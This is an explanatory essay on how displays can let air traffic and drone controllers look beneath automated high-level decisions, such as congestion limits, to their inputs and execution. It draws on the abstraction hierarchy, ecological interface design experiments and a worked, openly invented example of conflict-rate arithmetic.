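# Automation transparency for downward transitions: how operators can inspect the basis and the execution of high-level automated decisions

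## Why an operator needs to look beneath a high-level decision

A system has automation transparency when its display lets the operator see what the automation is doing and on what basis. The operator, for instance an air traffic controller, supervises the automation and can intervene in it. Much automation now shows the operator a finished result, such as a plan or a limit, but not the data behind it or the many small actions that follow from it. To judge whether the result is good, the operator has to move down from it to those data and actions, which is called a downward transition.

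Jonas Lundberg and Björn Johansson describe a simple case of this in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems* (online 2020, print 2021). It is a prototype for managing drone traffic in which the operator doesn't steer any drones. A heat map shows the operator how congested the airspace is. If the congestion is too high, the operator sets a limit with a slider, and the automation then grants fewer flights.

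Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A person sets goals and constraints, automation does the continuous work within them, and the person watches the outcome and steps in when something looks wrong. It is hard to see how else to manage drones over a city. A controller of ordinary aircraft monitors each one individually and can handle only about 7 to 15 at a time in a sector, according to Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021), in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*. Drones cross the screen faster, because the distances are short, and can run into many conflicts within a brief period. Lundberg, Arvola and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive work analysis in the conceptual design of first-of-a-kind systems*, estimated that Norrköping, a Swedish city of 140,000 people, would have 174 drone deliveries an hour, assuming 5.5 packages per resident per year, all flown in the daytime.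 With drones that can fly for 30 minutes, as many as 87 could be in the air at once. They also cite an estimate that controlling drones individually in the United States could require 35 times the existing workforce by 2020. That forecast now looks wrong, but the argument depends on the ratio of drones to controllers, not on the year.

An operator who leaves individual drones to automation is still responsible for them. Lundberg and colleagues treat people as accountable for traffic management however automated it is, and they quote airspace users who want a human in the loop of any future system. Linköping University's *UTM CITY* project, through which Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius carried out their study, describes its core challenge as heavy urban air traffic, a high level of automation, and a human in the loop.

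It is less clear what that human can do. When Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius held a workshop with people from air traffic control, the participants repeatedly mentioned "The Computer in Brussels", their name for a centralised automated process whose instructions they simply follow. The researchers argue that if automation pushes people out of control in this way, they need to see how it decides and have new ways to affect it in order to regain some control. A slider lets them affect the automation but doesn't show them how it decides.

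### The six levels

Explaining what lies beneath a congestion limit requires an account of the layers between the limit and the drones. Lundberg and Johansson provide one in their Joint Control Framework, a method for describing how people and automation control a process together over time. The framework has six Levels of Autonomy in Cognitive Control (LACC), which are degrees of abstraction at which one can describe a system, from physical objects at the bottom to purposes at the top. The examples below draw on the drone scenarios of Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius.

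| Level | Concern | Example from drone traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6. Frames | Why: what kind of situation this is, and the overall approach to it | Seeing the drones as a delivery service and not as entertainment |
| 5. Effects | Why: the effects that people want to achieve | Safe traffic |
| 4. Values | What: how far to pursue each goal, with indicators, thresholds and trade-offs | A limit on congestion |
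| 3. Generic plans and functions | What: reusable plans, structures and patterns | A temporary no-fly zone, or geofence, as a standard building block |
| 2. Implementations | How: the particular resources and execution of a plan | Fitting that geofence to one delivery hub |
| 1. Physical | How: objects, their positions, and specific actions on them | The position of one drone, and the steering of it |

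Most of this comes from the abstraction hierarchy, a layered description of work systems associated with the engineer Jens Rasmussen. In their 2018 study, Lundberg and colleagues took five levels from that tradition, running from objects up to functional purposes, and added a sixth on top, which they called situations. They added it because the traffic they were designing for did not exist, so they had no working practice to analyse and had to begin by imagining situations and asking what would happen in them. These six levels correspond closely to the six in the table.

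*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) treats a level as separate from the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does. For example, one automated system might refuse a flight by itself, and another might propose the refusal and wait for approval. The two systems differ in degree of automation but do the same kind of work on the same level. The paper also extends the six levels to ordinary aircraft, where level 1 includes an aircraft's altitude and speed, and level 4 includes the controller's workload.

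Assigning an item to a level takes some judgement. A geofence, for example, belongs to level 3 as a type of plan and to level 2 once someone has sized and placed it around a particular hub. To handle this, Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius first laid out events in chronological order, then checked and adjusted the level of each in a separate step.

The framework is conceptual. Lundberg and Johansson illustrate it with two episodes and say they had not validated it in a completed design cycle. It gives designers a vocabulary and a way to spot where a display leaves a gap for the operator to cross. Experiments are needed to show whether operators do better once a display closes that gap.

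### Moving between levels

The framework describes an operator's work using three kinds of points. The operator receives information at a perception point, makes a decision at a decision point, and can affect the process at an action point. Each point has a time and a level, and the framework's notation, the Score, shows the points as dots on six parallel lines. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius acknowledge that single dots are a simplification, because perception and deliberation take time.

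In the episode with the heat map and the slider, all three points lie on level 4. The operator sees a congestion value, judges it too high, and sets a congestion limit. The operator can work with one kind of description throughout, because the automation translates the limit into decisions about flights.

Without the heat map, the operator sees only where the drones are (level 1) and has to work out from their positions whether the airspace is congested (still a level 4 question). This is an upward transition, in which the operator moves from low-level information, or a low-level action, to its higher-level consequences. Positions alone are not enough to identify congestion. In their 2018 study, Lundberg and colleagues describe congestion in unstructured drone traffic as a state in which the drones exceed what their collision avoidance can cope with, and they note that the traffic may also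 exceed the area's radio capacity. Whether the same forty dots on the map are too many could therefore depend on the mix of drones.

Their own visualisation partly solved the problem by drawing rings around drones that were in conflict and avoiding each other. The rings gave the air traffic controllers in the workshop an impression of congestion, but no value for it. The later simulator of Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius had a similar gap, as it showed routes, drones and predicted conflicts but nothing on levels 4 to 6. In an episode of 3 minutes and 23 seconds that the researchers played through in the simulator, the person at the controls had to judge from the conflicts whether there were too many for the goal of an efficient airspace.

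An operator who reads congestion straight off a heat map no longer works it out from the drones, and so has no independent sense of whether the map is right. To check whether the automation is competent, the operator needs to make a downward transition, moving from a high-level item (such as the congestion value or the limit) to the lower levels from which the automation derived it or on which the automation carries it out.

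An operator can look at level 1 without being able to act there, and Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius designed for roughly this situation. In their architecture, the companies that fly the drones manage the steering, but the traffic controller still needs to be aware of what happens on that level. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately withheld steering from the controller, on the grounds that a controller who moved drones one by one would have no time to plan ahead. Seeing what the drones do still helps the controller decide how to adjust the things they can change, such as the limit or a geofence.

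### What the operator looks for

According to Lundberg and Johansson, an operator might look beneath a high-level result to learn where it came from or what the automation will do with it.

When the automation suggests a congestion level, the operator may need to inspect the basis of the suggestion, because a level 4 value based on poor data looks exactly like one based on good data. How much traffic an area can take depends partly on how well the drones in it can avoid each other under the day's conditions. If the automation has assumed more capable drones than the ones flying, the heat map and the slider do not show this. The error is at levels 1 and 2, in the properties of the drones and their equipment, and an operator can find it only by inspecting those levels.

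If instead the limit is sound and the operator chose it, the automation still has to put it into effect, and Lundberg and Johansson's other reason for looking beneath the decision is to inspect the plan for doing so. A limit on congestion doesn't specify whose flights the automation will turn away. This matters a good deal in a city where police and emergency healthcare have claims to priority, and when Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius discussed their scenario with air traffic controllers, they found that nobody had yet set a principle for who goes first. They also point out that specific implementations can have side effects on the goals at level 5. For example, noise emissions vary by drone model. The automation could therefore keep congestion under the limit while its choice of flights makes a neighbourhood noisier or delays an urgent delivery.

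An operator needs to check both the basis of a decision and its execution, because the automation can plan badly for a well-founded limit or correctly enforce a wrong one. An operator who has traced the limit back to its inputs still does not know which flights the automation will refuse.

A little evidence, from ordinary air traffic rather than drones, suggests that working controllers recognise this need themselves. In the 2025 study, Lundberg and colleagues showed a small group of air traffic control experts a prototype digital assistant that asked to take over a flight and resolve its conflicts with three other aircraft. The participants were reluctant, and before deciding whether the assistant could manage such a situation, they wanted to know which parameters it would consider and how it would respond if one of the other aircraft changed its route. These are close to the two questions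 above about what the decision rests on and how the plan will run.

The same people also complained about information they did not want, such as details of the conflict, which they would already know from working the sector. A different version of the assistant, which coordinated a flight from a neighbouring sector, gave them more detail than they needed. So a display that showed everything from the lower levels would probably have annoyed them too.

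The participants helped to design a third version of the assistant, which would operate two existing tools. One checks whether a direct route is clear of restricted areas, and the other checks it for conflicts with other aircraft. The controllers assessed the assistant by these lower-level functions. They were willing to trust it with the restricted areas but wanted to check for conflicts themselves. Lundberg and colleagues suspect that the controllers' trust attached more to the individual tools than to the assistant as a whole. But they also note that the controllers may have been more cautious about conflicts because those affect safety, while a shorter route affects efficiency. Only a handful of people took part in this one workshop, and nobody measured whether the missing information would have improved their decisions.

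Lundberg and Johansson's central requirement is that the operator must be able to see the relations between levels as well as the information at each level. It is easy to build a display that shows the information without the relations. For example, a screen with the heat map on one side and a map of every drone on the other shows levels 4 and 1, but the operator cannot tell which drones, or which assumptions about them, produced the high value in the city centre. After lowering the limit, the operator sees fewer drones but cannot tell which flights the automation refused because of the limit and which ones nobody requested.

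## The relations between levels that a display must show

To link the heat map to the map of drones, a designer has to decide which relations between a congestion value and a single drone to show. The drone's position is used to calculate the value, and keeping the drone on the ground would lower it. The drone also flies in a particular district, for a company whose deliveries compete with others for airspace. An operator who confuses these relations can draw a wrong conclusion even when every number on the display is correct.

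### The abstraction hierarchy

Engineers have worked out the relation between means and ends most fully. It structures Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, the source of most of the six levels. The hierarchy grew out of research on industrial safety, especially in nuclear plants, that began at Denmark's Risø laboratory in the 1960s. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, report that this research included reviews of 29 serious cases in nuclear power and 100 accidents in air transport. The researchers traced the damaging errors to unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated. They therefore wanted a description of a plant that would still help an operator when no procedure fitted.

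Every level of the hierarchy describes the whole system, but in different terms. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for a process plant. The top level describes the plant's purposes. The levels below it describe, in order, the flows of mass and energy, general functions such as heating, the components and their connections, and the appearance and location of those components.

A means–ends relation links one level to the next. The higher item is the reason for the lower one, and the lower item is the way to achieve the higher one. When an operator is looking at the flow of water into a boiler, for example, the level above shows that the boiler has to replace what leaves as steam, and the level below shows which pump and valve deliver the water.

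Which level counts as the "why", the "what" or the "how" depends on where the operator starts. The flow of water is the "what" for someone looking at it, the "how" for someone thinking about the boiler's water balance, and the "why" for someone repairing the pump. Lundberg and Johansson instead attach the words to fixed levels, with "why" always at the top. A more detailed table in their appendix swaps "what" and "how". The swap may be a mistake, but it does little harm because the words are relative to the operator's starting point.

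The links between levels rarely form a simple tree, because one action can affect several goals and one goal can have several means. *Design of Information Content and Layout for Process Control* (Ham and Yoon, 2001) gives an example from a simulated nuclear plant. When an operator changes the flow of water into the steam generators, the boilers that the reactor heats, both their water level and their pressure change. The level belongs to the mass balance and the pressure to the energy balance, so the action serves or upsets two goals.

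Vicente and Rasmussen argue that means–ends links make fault-finding efficient, and illustrate this with a broken television. A technician first considers the set as a few general functions, finds that the power supply is faulty, and then examines only the components that the power supply depends on. A hierarchy of parts also narrows the search, but it may lead to the wrong components because it groups everything on a circuit board together, including components that may have nothing to do with the failed function.

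They also cite studies of electronics troubleshooters, programmers, chess players and nuclear plant operators. Researchers could map what these people did onto an abstraction hierarchy, and in nearly all the studies people began at a high level and worked down. This is fairly weak evidence that people think in such a hierarchy, because the analysts did the mapping, but it does suggest that a downward transition is a natural way to look for a fault.

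### From the hierarchy to a display

Ecological interface design is Vicente and Rasmussen's method for turning an abstraction hierarchy into a display that makes a system's constraints visible at several levels of abstraction. The hierarchy determines what information to show, but the designer must still decide what form it should take.

Vicente and Rasmussen base the form of the display on Rasmussen's distinction between behaviour based on skills, rules and knowledge. A skilled operator can act almost automatically, or can recognise a cue and apply a rule. Both depend on perception, which is fast and takes little effort but works only in familiar situations. In a new situation the operator has to reason from knowledge of the system, which is slow and error-prone. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic.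 More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the spread of the arithmetic answers was more than ten times as wide. An ecological display should therefore let the operator see as much as possible directly, and also provide enough information to reason from when recognition fails.

What the operator should see is whether the system's constraints hold. In a steam generator, one such constraint governs the water level. Ham and Yoon's simulation contains a longer version of this equation:

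level now = level a moment ago + inflow − outflow

An operator who sees only the level and the valve settings can tell that the level has risen, but not whether it should have. If the display also shows that inflow and outflow are equal while the level rises, the operator can see that the equation no longer holds and that water must be entering from somewhere else. One fault in the simulation, a ruptured tube that lets reactor coolant into the steam generator, produces this pattern. Vicente and Rasmussen treat detecting a fault as detecting a broken constraint, which is possible only if the display shows every variable in that constraint.

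*Ecological interface design two decades on*, a review of applications since the 1992 article, found that designers varied in how they used the method's two fundamental components. A good result for one "ecological" display therefore may not hold for another.

### Six relations

An operator needs more than means–ends links to check an automated result. The table lists six relations and gives, for each, the data a system must store to show it and the mistake an operator is liable to make without it.

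| Relation | Definition | Data to keep | Error when it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Means–ends | The lower item helps to achieve the higher one | The goals that each item serves, and the items that serve each goal | Removing something that another goal also needs |
| Part–whole | The smaller item is a component of the larger one | Which parts belong to which subsystem or area, and when | Restricting a whole district because of one delivery hub |
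| Computed-from | The automation used the lower item to calculate the higher one | The inputs, with their sources and times, the assumptions and the formula | Trusting a value that rests on old or wrong data |
| Limited-by | A constraint or threshold bounds the item | The limit, its origin, and the item's distance from it | Relaxing a limit that is not the one holding traffic back |
| Traded-against | A gain on one goal costs something on another | The weights or order of priority, and the scores of rejected options | Taking a deliberate sacrifice for a mistake and reversing it |
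| Assigned-to | A resource carries out a function for some period | The resource, the function, and the start and end times | Counting on a resource that is already in use |

Means–ends and computed-from relations are the easiest to confuse, because both run downwards from a high-level value. They nearly coincide in the steam generator, where the inflow is both an input to the balance and the operator's means of correcting it. They differ more in drone traffic. A wind forecast might go into a congestion value, since wind affects how well drones can avoid each other, but operators cannot reduce congestion by changing the wind. Closing a landing site might reduce congestion even though the calculation does not include it. An operator needs the forecast to check the congestion value and the landing site to reduce it. If a display draws both links the same way, the operator has to work out which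 is which.

A display must show the source of each limit as well as its value. If it shows only a single congestion threshold, the operator cannot tell whether the threshold comes from collision avoidance or radio capacity. Better weather could justify a higher limit if the threshold comes from collision avoidance, but it would not increase radio capacity.

Trade-offs come in at least two forms, which require different records. The automation might add up weighted scores, so that a large saving in delay can outweigh a little more noise. Or it might follow what Lundberg and Johansson call a value ladder, in which it pursues a second aim only if it cannot achieve the first. An operator who assumes weights where the automation has a ladder will wrongly expect a concession once enough delay accumulates. To understand either kind of trade-off, the operator has to see both the chosen plan and a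 rejected option, including the rejected option's disadvantages.

The assignment of resources differs from a means–ends link, and the difference becomes apparent when two functions need the same resource. A landing pad is a means of making deliveries whether or not a drone is using it, but its availability at ten past three depends on the assignment. A hospital drone and a parcel drone can each have a valid plan that uses the pad at that time, and the conflict is visible only when the display shows the two assignments together.

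Lundberg and Johansson use a diagram to give examples of the relations within and between the six levels that an operator may need to see. The diagram divides each level into functions and plans, and it includes loosely ordered dependencies between functions on level 3. The table above omits order in time because it matters mainly for following a plan. The other relations have counterparts in Lundberg and Johansson's text. They place calculations and trade-offs on level 4, and resource assignment and implementation-specific constraints on level 2. They also describe part–whole relations as a challenge for the interface. But neither they nor Vicente and Rasmussen sort the relations into these six types or match them with stored data and errors. That arrangement extends their work, and no experiment supports the list as a whole.

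### What Ham and Yoon found

Experiments provide evidence about means–ends links. Early tests of ecological displays usually compared them with traditional displays that showed only physical data. The ecological displays had more abstract information and cleverer graphics, so it was hard to know which had helped. Dong-Han Ham and Wan Chul Yoon, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, removed the graphics and varied the information. They ran three experiments on a simplified simulation of a nuclear plant's secondary cooling system, which uses heat from the reactor to make steam that drives a turbine, then condenses the steam and pumps the water back. *The Effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted Information in Process Control Tasks* (Ham and Yoon, 2000) reports the results of all three together.

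All the displays showed the plant's goals and the state of its components. In the earliest experiment, some participants saw only this information. A second group also saw general functions, such as the flow rate through each valve, and a third saw balances of mass and energy instead of the functions. Participants were best at finding faults in components when they saw the functions, next best when they saw the balances, and worst when they saw neither.

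Ham and Yoon favor the explanation that the balances had no direct means–ends link to the components. A person who saw that mass was out of balance still had to work out the flows to trace the problem to a valve. Ham and Yoon also acknowledge a simpler possibility, that finding these faults required less information about balances. If their preferred explanation is right, the heat map beside the drone map would have the same weakness, because it also skips the levels in between.

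They then showed everyone the functions, and tested whether the balances added anything and whether the layout mattered. One display had components and functions. A second added the balances, each with a sign showing whether inflow equalled, exceeded or fell short of outflow. A third had the same information as the second but placed each balance with the flows that determine it.

Twelve undergraduates with no experience of process control, four for each display, trained for about three hours and then diagnosed nine faults. Diagnosis took an average of 220 seconds with components and functions, 140 with the balances and 126 with the grouped layout, but individual times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Of six measures, only the number of warning alarms differed reliably between the displays, with averages of 38.8, 15.4 and 9.0.

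Ham and Yoon then made the task harder and the grouping more explicit. Fifteen graduate students, five for each display, had about four hours of training and then worked on eight 480-second problems. They had to bring several interdependent variables into target ranges and hold them there. At an unpredictable moment a component failed, and the students had to diagnose the fault while still running the plant. The table gives the averages, with diagnosis times reported as ranks because some participants ran out of time.

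| Measure (lower is better) | Components and functions | Balances added | Same information, grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis time, average rank out of 15 | 10.63 | 8.78 | 4.60 |
| Deviation from targets before the fault | 323.7 | 310.2 | 270.6 |
| Deviation from targets after the fault | 394.5 | 210.0 | 58.8 |
| Alarms for exceeding a limit | 89.2 | 43.5 | 25.1 |
| Automatic safety recoveries | 1.23 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

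Before the fault, the displays did not differ reliably in how well people held the targets, but after it they differed a great deal. The balances alone nearly halved the deviation, and grouping cut the remaining deviation by 72 percent. Ham and Yoon suggest that people who could diagnose the fault more easily had more attention left for running the plant.

Ham and Yoon conclude that showing the relations mattered more than merely displaying the balances. This seems right for diagnosis, since the balances made no reliable difference until the layout connected them to the flows. It is less clear for safety, because adding the balances halved the number of alarms for exceeding a limit, and the further drop with grouping was not statistically significant.

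The comparison between the last two columns is the most useful one here because both displays had the same content, so extra information can't explain why people did better. But the layout put each balance next to its means and also grouped related flows, which partly showed the plant's physical structure. Ham and Yoon accept that this grouping may account for some of the benefit. Only five students used each display, which is a very small sample. They were looking for broken valves, not checking a recommendation from automation, so applying the result to the drone controller's slider is an inference.

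Ham and Yoon draw three principles for design:

- Show information at multiple levels of abstraction.
- Show the means–ends relations between levels explicitly, especially for demanding analytical tasks.
- Arrange each level so that the operator can combine parts into larger wholes.

In their 2000 paper, they recommended displaying all the levels, which goes beyond the evidence because none of the displays varied the lowest level, the appearance and location of components. The comparison of layouts most directly supports the principle about means–ends relations. The principle about parts and wholes rests more on the experience of building the displays, because no experiment varied part–whole relations separately. According to the abstract in Middlesex University's record of Ham and Yoon's 2001 paper, designers used the results in the interfaces of Korea's next-generation nuclear plants.

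### Ways of drawing a relation

Ham and Yoon showed relations by placing related items next to each other, so the operator doesn't have to click or remember anything to see them. This quickly stops working when the links are many-to-many, because an item can only be in one place. Their revised layout avoided this problem by putting a steam generator's flows under a joint heading for mass and energy, which works because the two balances share most of their means. A drone that affects congestion in one district, noise in another and a hospital's delivery schedule has no such obvious place.

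In *Putting It All Together*, Burns (2000) built three ecological displays for a simulated industrial-scale conventional power plant. The displays put items with a means–ends link close together in space only, in time only, or in both. People detected faults fastest with the space-only display, which Burns counts as a low level of integration. They diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately with the display that put linked items close together in both space and time.

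The best layout for detecting a problem may not be the best for diagnosing it. A downward transition is closer to diagnosis, since the operator already has a result and wants to know its basis. Given Burns's result, a designer should show the high-level item and its basis together, even if a sparser screen is better for routine monitoring.

This counts against drill-down, at least in its simplest form, where the operator clicks on a value and a new page replaces the old one. Drill-down can hold any amount of detail without cluttering the main screen, but the operator has to remember the value while examining its inputs, and has to suspect a problem before clicking. A panel that opens beside the heat map would keep the value in view, but the operator would still have to suspect a problem before opening it.

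Connecting lines keep both ends of a relation in view and can join items that are far apart. The designer can also label them to distinguish an input from a means. But a display can need too many lines. The 87 drones that might be over Norrköping at once, each tied to four goals, would need 348. Lines probably suit the upper levels, which have only a handful of goals and limits.

Linked highlighting shows only the relations of the item the operator selects. Pointing at a red patch on the heat map could highlight the drones that raised its value, and pointing at one of those drones could highlight every value it affects. This handles many-to-many links better than placement does. But a highlight shows only that two things are connected. Unless the designer uses different colours or labels for different relations, the operator cannot tell whether a highlighted drone is an input to the congestion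 value or a flight that the automation plans to refuse.

Ham and Yoon's experiments and Burns's study are about proximity, so they don't directly compare lines with highlighting. *Ecological displays, information integration, and display format* (2014) is relevant when the information does not fit on one screen. Its experiment spread ecological displays over several small screens and found that consistent graphical codes improved performance, especially on harder tasks. Overall performance was also better with displays integrated by system than with displays integrated by task. A designer who has to separate the levels can at least keep each drone's colour and symbol the same wherever it appears.

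### Faults that nobody foresaw

All these techniques show relations that a designer has already put into the system. The designer may have left out the relation that matters, most likely in the rare faults where the operator most needs help.

Vicente and Rasmussen distinguish events that are familiar to operators, events that are unfamiliar but that designers anticipated, and events that nobody anticipated. Designers usually chose the contents of a display by listing possible faults and working out what an operator would need for each, which by definition leaves out unanticipated faults. Vicente and Rasmussen propose that designers instead describe the constraints that hold when the system works correctly. A fault changes how the system behaves, so it breaks at least one of these constraints. If the display shows all the constraints that matter to the system's goals, the operator can see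 that one has broken even if nobody predicted the cause. They cite as an example a program by the artificial intelligence researcher Randall Davis that diagnosed electronic circuits by comparing actual values with those that a working circuit would produce.

This reply works well when physics supplies the constraints. Because water is conserved, a leak upsets the mass balance even if no engineer anticipated it. But the designer must now list every constraint instead of every fault, and may miss some. If nobody models radio capacity, drones may lose contact with the ground while every constraint on the screen still holds. Vicente and Rasmussen also concede that an operator may overlook or misread a broken constraint that the display does show.

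Ham and Yoon's results only partly support the reply. The faults in the main tests were new to the participants, and the displays did not depend on a list of faults. But the researchers had programmed every fault, and each affected something the displays already represented. The experiments show that people can use such a display on faults they have not met before, but did not test what happens when the model behind the display is missing something.

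These relations are harder to show for drone traffic than for a power plant, because policy governs much of drone traffic. *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management* (Rasmussen, 1985) distinguishes causal systems from intentional ones, which depend on people's purposes. No law of nature determines whether a police drone has priority over a delivery drone. If the priority rule is wrong, the automation can follow it perfectly without violating any constraint shown on the display.

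Some constraints in traffic management resemble a mass balance. Every flight request must be granted, refused, withdrawn or still waiting, so the four counts should add up to the number of requests. A display that showed these counts alongside the total would reveal requests that had disappeared and let the operator distinguish flights that the automation refused from flights that nobody requested.

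## Tracing a suggested congestion limit to its inputs

Suppose the automation suggests a limit of 30 drones at once over a 100 km² district, and the controller must decide whether to accept it or move the slider. The district and its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short, but the formula behind the limit is from research on how often aircraft come into conflict.

### From tolerated risk to 30 drones

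The automation bases its suggested limit on how much risk the city tolerates and how much risk a given number of drones creates. The example measures risk in conflicts per hour, where a conflict is a pair of drones that would pass closer than the required distance if neither took avoiding action. The city tolerates at most 30 conflicts per hour. The limit on drones is also 30, but this is a coincidence.

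The automation predicts conflicts with a gas model, which treats aircraft like gas molecules moving at random. *Aircraft collision models* (Endoh, 1982) described this kind of model as a way to estimate how often aircraft will collide in midair. The example adapts a version from *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models* (Sunil, Þórðarson and colleagues, 2018), which multiplies the number of pairs of aircraft by the probability that any one pair is in conflict.

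With N drones there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. To get the probability for one pair, imagine that one drone stands still and the other moves relative to it. The moving drone sweeps out a strip that extends the required distance s to either side, so the strip is 2s wide and gets longer by the relative speed every second. The probability of a conflict is the area of the strip divided by the area A of the district. Over an hour, this gives:

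conflicts per hour = [N(N − 1)/2] × 2 × s × v_rel × 3600 / A

The relative speed v_rel is zero for two drones flying the same way and twice their speed v for two flying head-on. If all headings are equally likely, it averages 4v/π, or about 1.27 times v. Sunil and colleagues' own formula is three-dimensional and gives the number of conflicts predicted within a look-ahead time. The hourly version follows from it if all the drones fly at the same height, the look-ahead time is an hour, and new drones replace the ones that land.

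In the example, the drones fly at 15 m/s and must stay 50 m apart. Their average relative speed is 19.1 m/s, and each pair produces about 0.069 conflicts an hour. Thirty drones make 435 pairs and produce 29.9 conflicts an hour. A thirty-first drone would add 30 pairs and raise the rate to 32 conflicts an hour, which is too many.

A display of this derivation might contain the following items, all of them invented for the example.

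| Item | Level | Value | Source and age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested limit | 4 | 30 drones | Calculated a minute ago |
| Predicted conflict rate | 4 | 29.9 an hour with 30 drones | Gas model, calculated a minute ago |
| Tolerated conflict rate | 4 | 30 an hour | City decision, last year |
| Traffic model | 3 | Random headings, even spread, equal speeds, one height | Designer's assumption, not checked in this district |
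| Separation distance | 2 | 50 m | Test of positioning equipment, 14 months ago |
| Speed | 1 | 15 m/s | Drones' reports over the past hour |
| Positions | 1 | One per drone | Drones' reports over the past few seconds |

The formula doesn't use the individual positions, but the automation uses them to count the drones in the district, and their accuracy affects how far apart the drones need to stay.

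Suppose the positions have become less accurate since the equipment test, so drones now need to be 100 m apart to be equally safe. Each pair then produces twice as many conflicts. The limit should be 21 drones, and 30 drones would produce about 60 conflicts an hour, twice what the city tolerates. If the automation still uses the old distance, it will keep suggesting 30. Operators have no reason to doubt the suggestion if that is all they see, but seeing the derivation would at least let them notice that the safety distance is based on a test from 14 months ago.

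The derivation is also useful when the automation is right. If the city halved the tolerated rate to 15 conflicts an hour and the distance stayed at 50 m, the limit would again be 21. An operator who sees only the suggestion fall from 30 to 21 can't tell whether the equipment has got worse or the city has lowered the tolerated rate. The operator might ask a technician to look at the positioning system in the first case, but there is nothing to repair in the second.

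### What the traffic model leaves out

According to Sunil and colleagues, the simple formula assumes that all aircraft fly at the same speed, that their headings are uniformly distributed, and that they are spread evenly in altitude and across the area. They think real traffic is unlikely to meet all four assumptions, so they broke them one at a time in simulations and compared the number of conflicts with the formula's prediction. The simulated aircraft were airliners flying at an average of 400 knots and required to stay 5 nautical miles apart, so the percentages may not carry over to drones.

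When all four assumptions held, the prediction was 97.6% accurate. Unequal speeds made almost no difference as long as the average stayed the same, but headings mattered more. When most aircraft flew in roughly the same direction, the number of conflicts was only about 77 to 81% of what the formula predicted, because aircraft on similar headings approach each other slowly. An operator relying on the formula would be too cautious in that case.

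Crowding has the opposite effect. In the altitude distributions that Sunil and colleagues tried, a pair of aircraft was 1.7 to 2 times as likely to be close enough in height to conflict as with an even spread, and the simple formula predicted too few conflicts. They expected the same problem with hot spots, where traffic bunches together on the map. In the constructed district, if 15 of the 30 drones gather in 10 km² around a delivery hub, those 15 alone produce about 72 conflicts an hour. The formula still gives 29.9 for the whole district because it contains only the number of drones and the total area.

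Sunil and colleagues propose accounting for hot spots by dividing the district into areas of roughly even density and adding up the conflicts within and between them. They also propose corrections for the other assumptions, and those for headings and altitudes brought the accuracy back to about the level of the ideal case. Someone has to notice that a correction is needed, so a display should state each assumption in terms that the operator can compare with the traffic. "Gas model" means little to most controllers, but they can check "assumes drones are spread evenly over the district" against a map in a few seconds.

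The assumption of random headings may be wrong in cities. In *Capacity of a constrained urban airspace*, Aarts, Ellerbroek and Knoop consider small aircraft that can fly only in the low airspace directly above the roads. These drones would meet along streets and at junctions, and their headings would follow the street plan.

In *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity*, Kendall and Clarke (2026) model traffic on set routes. They treat each stream of aircraft as a series of arrivals with known spacing, and calculate an upper bound on how often aircraft from different streams reach a crossing or merging point too close together. In a check of one part of the calculation against simulation, the approximation overestimated the probability of a conflict by up to about 24%. They also found that a moderate number of routes worked better than very few or very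 many.

Even the word "conflict" needs a definition on the screen, because Sunil and colleagues use it for a predicted loss of separation, while Kendall and Clarke use it for an actual one. A controller who mistook 30 predicted conflicts for actual ones would be needlessly alarmed, and mistaking actual conflicts for predicted ones would be worse.

The formula also varies between papers. *Modeling the Intrinsic Safety of Unstructured and Layered Airspace Designs* (Tra, Sunil and colleagues, 2017) gives a two-dimensional version that uses the aircraft's own speed v where the example uses 4v/π. In the constructed district, this would raise the limit from 30 to 33. The paper's full model includes a constant fitted to simulations, which can compensate for this difference, but a designer who copied the two-dimensional formula without the constant would get a limit three drones higher. The reason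 would be hard to find unless the system recorded which formula it used.

### Published estimates of capacity

There is no agreed figure for how many drones a city's airspace can hold. In *A Threshold Based Airspace Capacity Estimation Method for UAS Traffic Management System*, Bulusu and Polishchuk propose a general way to calculate one. The planner chooses several measures, such as safety or noise, and sets an acceptable limit for each. Each measure has a traffic level at which it becomes very likely to exceed its limit, and the capacity of the airspace is the lowest of these traffic levels.

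In *Capacity Estimation for Low Altitude Airspace*, Bulusu, Sengupta and colleagues applied this to the San Francisco Bay Area. Their simulated drones flew straight from origin to destination, all at the same speed and height. Origins and destinations followed population density, so traffic was not spread evenly as it is in the gas model. When two drones were about to come too close, the one that had started later dropped below the other. The researchers considered the airspace safe if no more than one drone was lost per 1,000 flight hours, a limit proposed by the American research organisation MITRE. They considered it efficient if avoiding other drones lengthened flights by no more than 10%.

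Safety failed first, at around 5,000 flights a day. The exact point depended on the distance at which the simulation counted two drones as colliding. At 2.5 m, capacity was between 5,000 and 20,000 flights a day, and at 20 m it was between 1,000 and 5,000. The researchers conclude that some form of traffic management will be necessary beyond 5,000 flights a day. They say they ignored sensor and navigation errors, buildings, wind, and drone breakdowns. Navigation errors cut the constructed limit from 30 to 21, so 5,000 may well be too high for the simple system they simulated, although they expect better avoidance technology to raise that figure.

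The constructed limit and this estimate measure different things, so comparing them mostly shows that a capacity figure means little without its measure of risk. If each flight lasts half an hour, 30 drones at once amount to 60 flights an hour, or 1,440 a day if they fly around the clock. That is more than a quarter of the Bay Area's 5,000, in a district many times smaller. But the Bay Area study counts drones lost after they have tried to avoid each other, while the example counts conflicts before any avoidance, and its tolerated rate is invented.

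For aircraft with crews, researchers have usually estimated the capacity of a sector from the workload of controllers and pilots, according to Bulusu and colleagues. One American measure is the largest number of aircraft that a controller can handle at once. Another is a weighted sum of the factors that make traffic complicated. Bulusu and colleagues object that these estimates are highly subjective, because they depend on the judgement of the controllers in the experiments, and that they rest on the assumption that the controller is the bottleneck.

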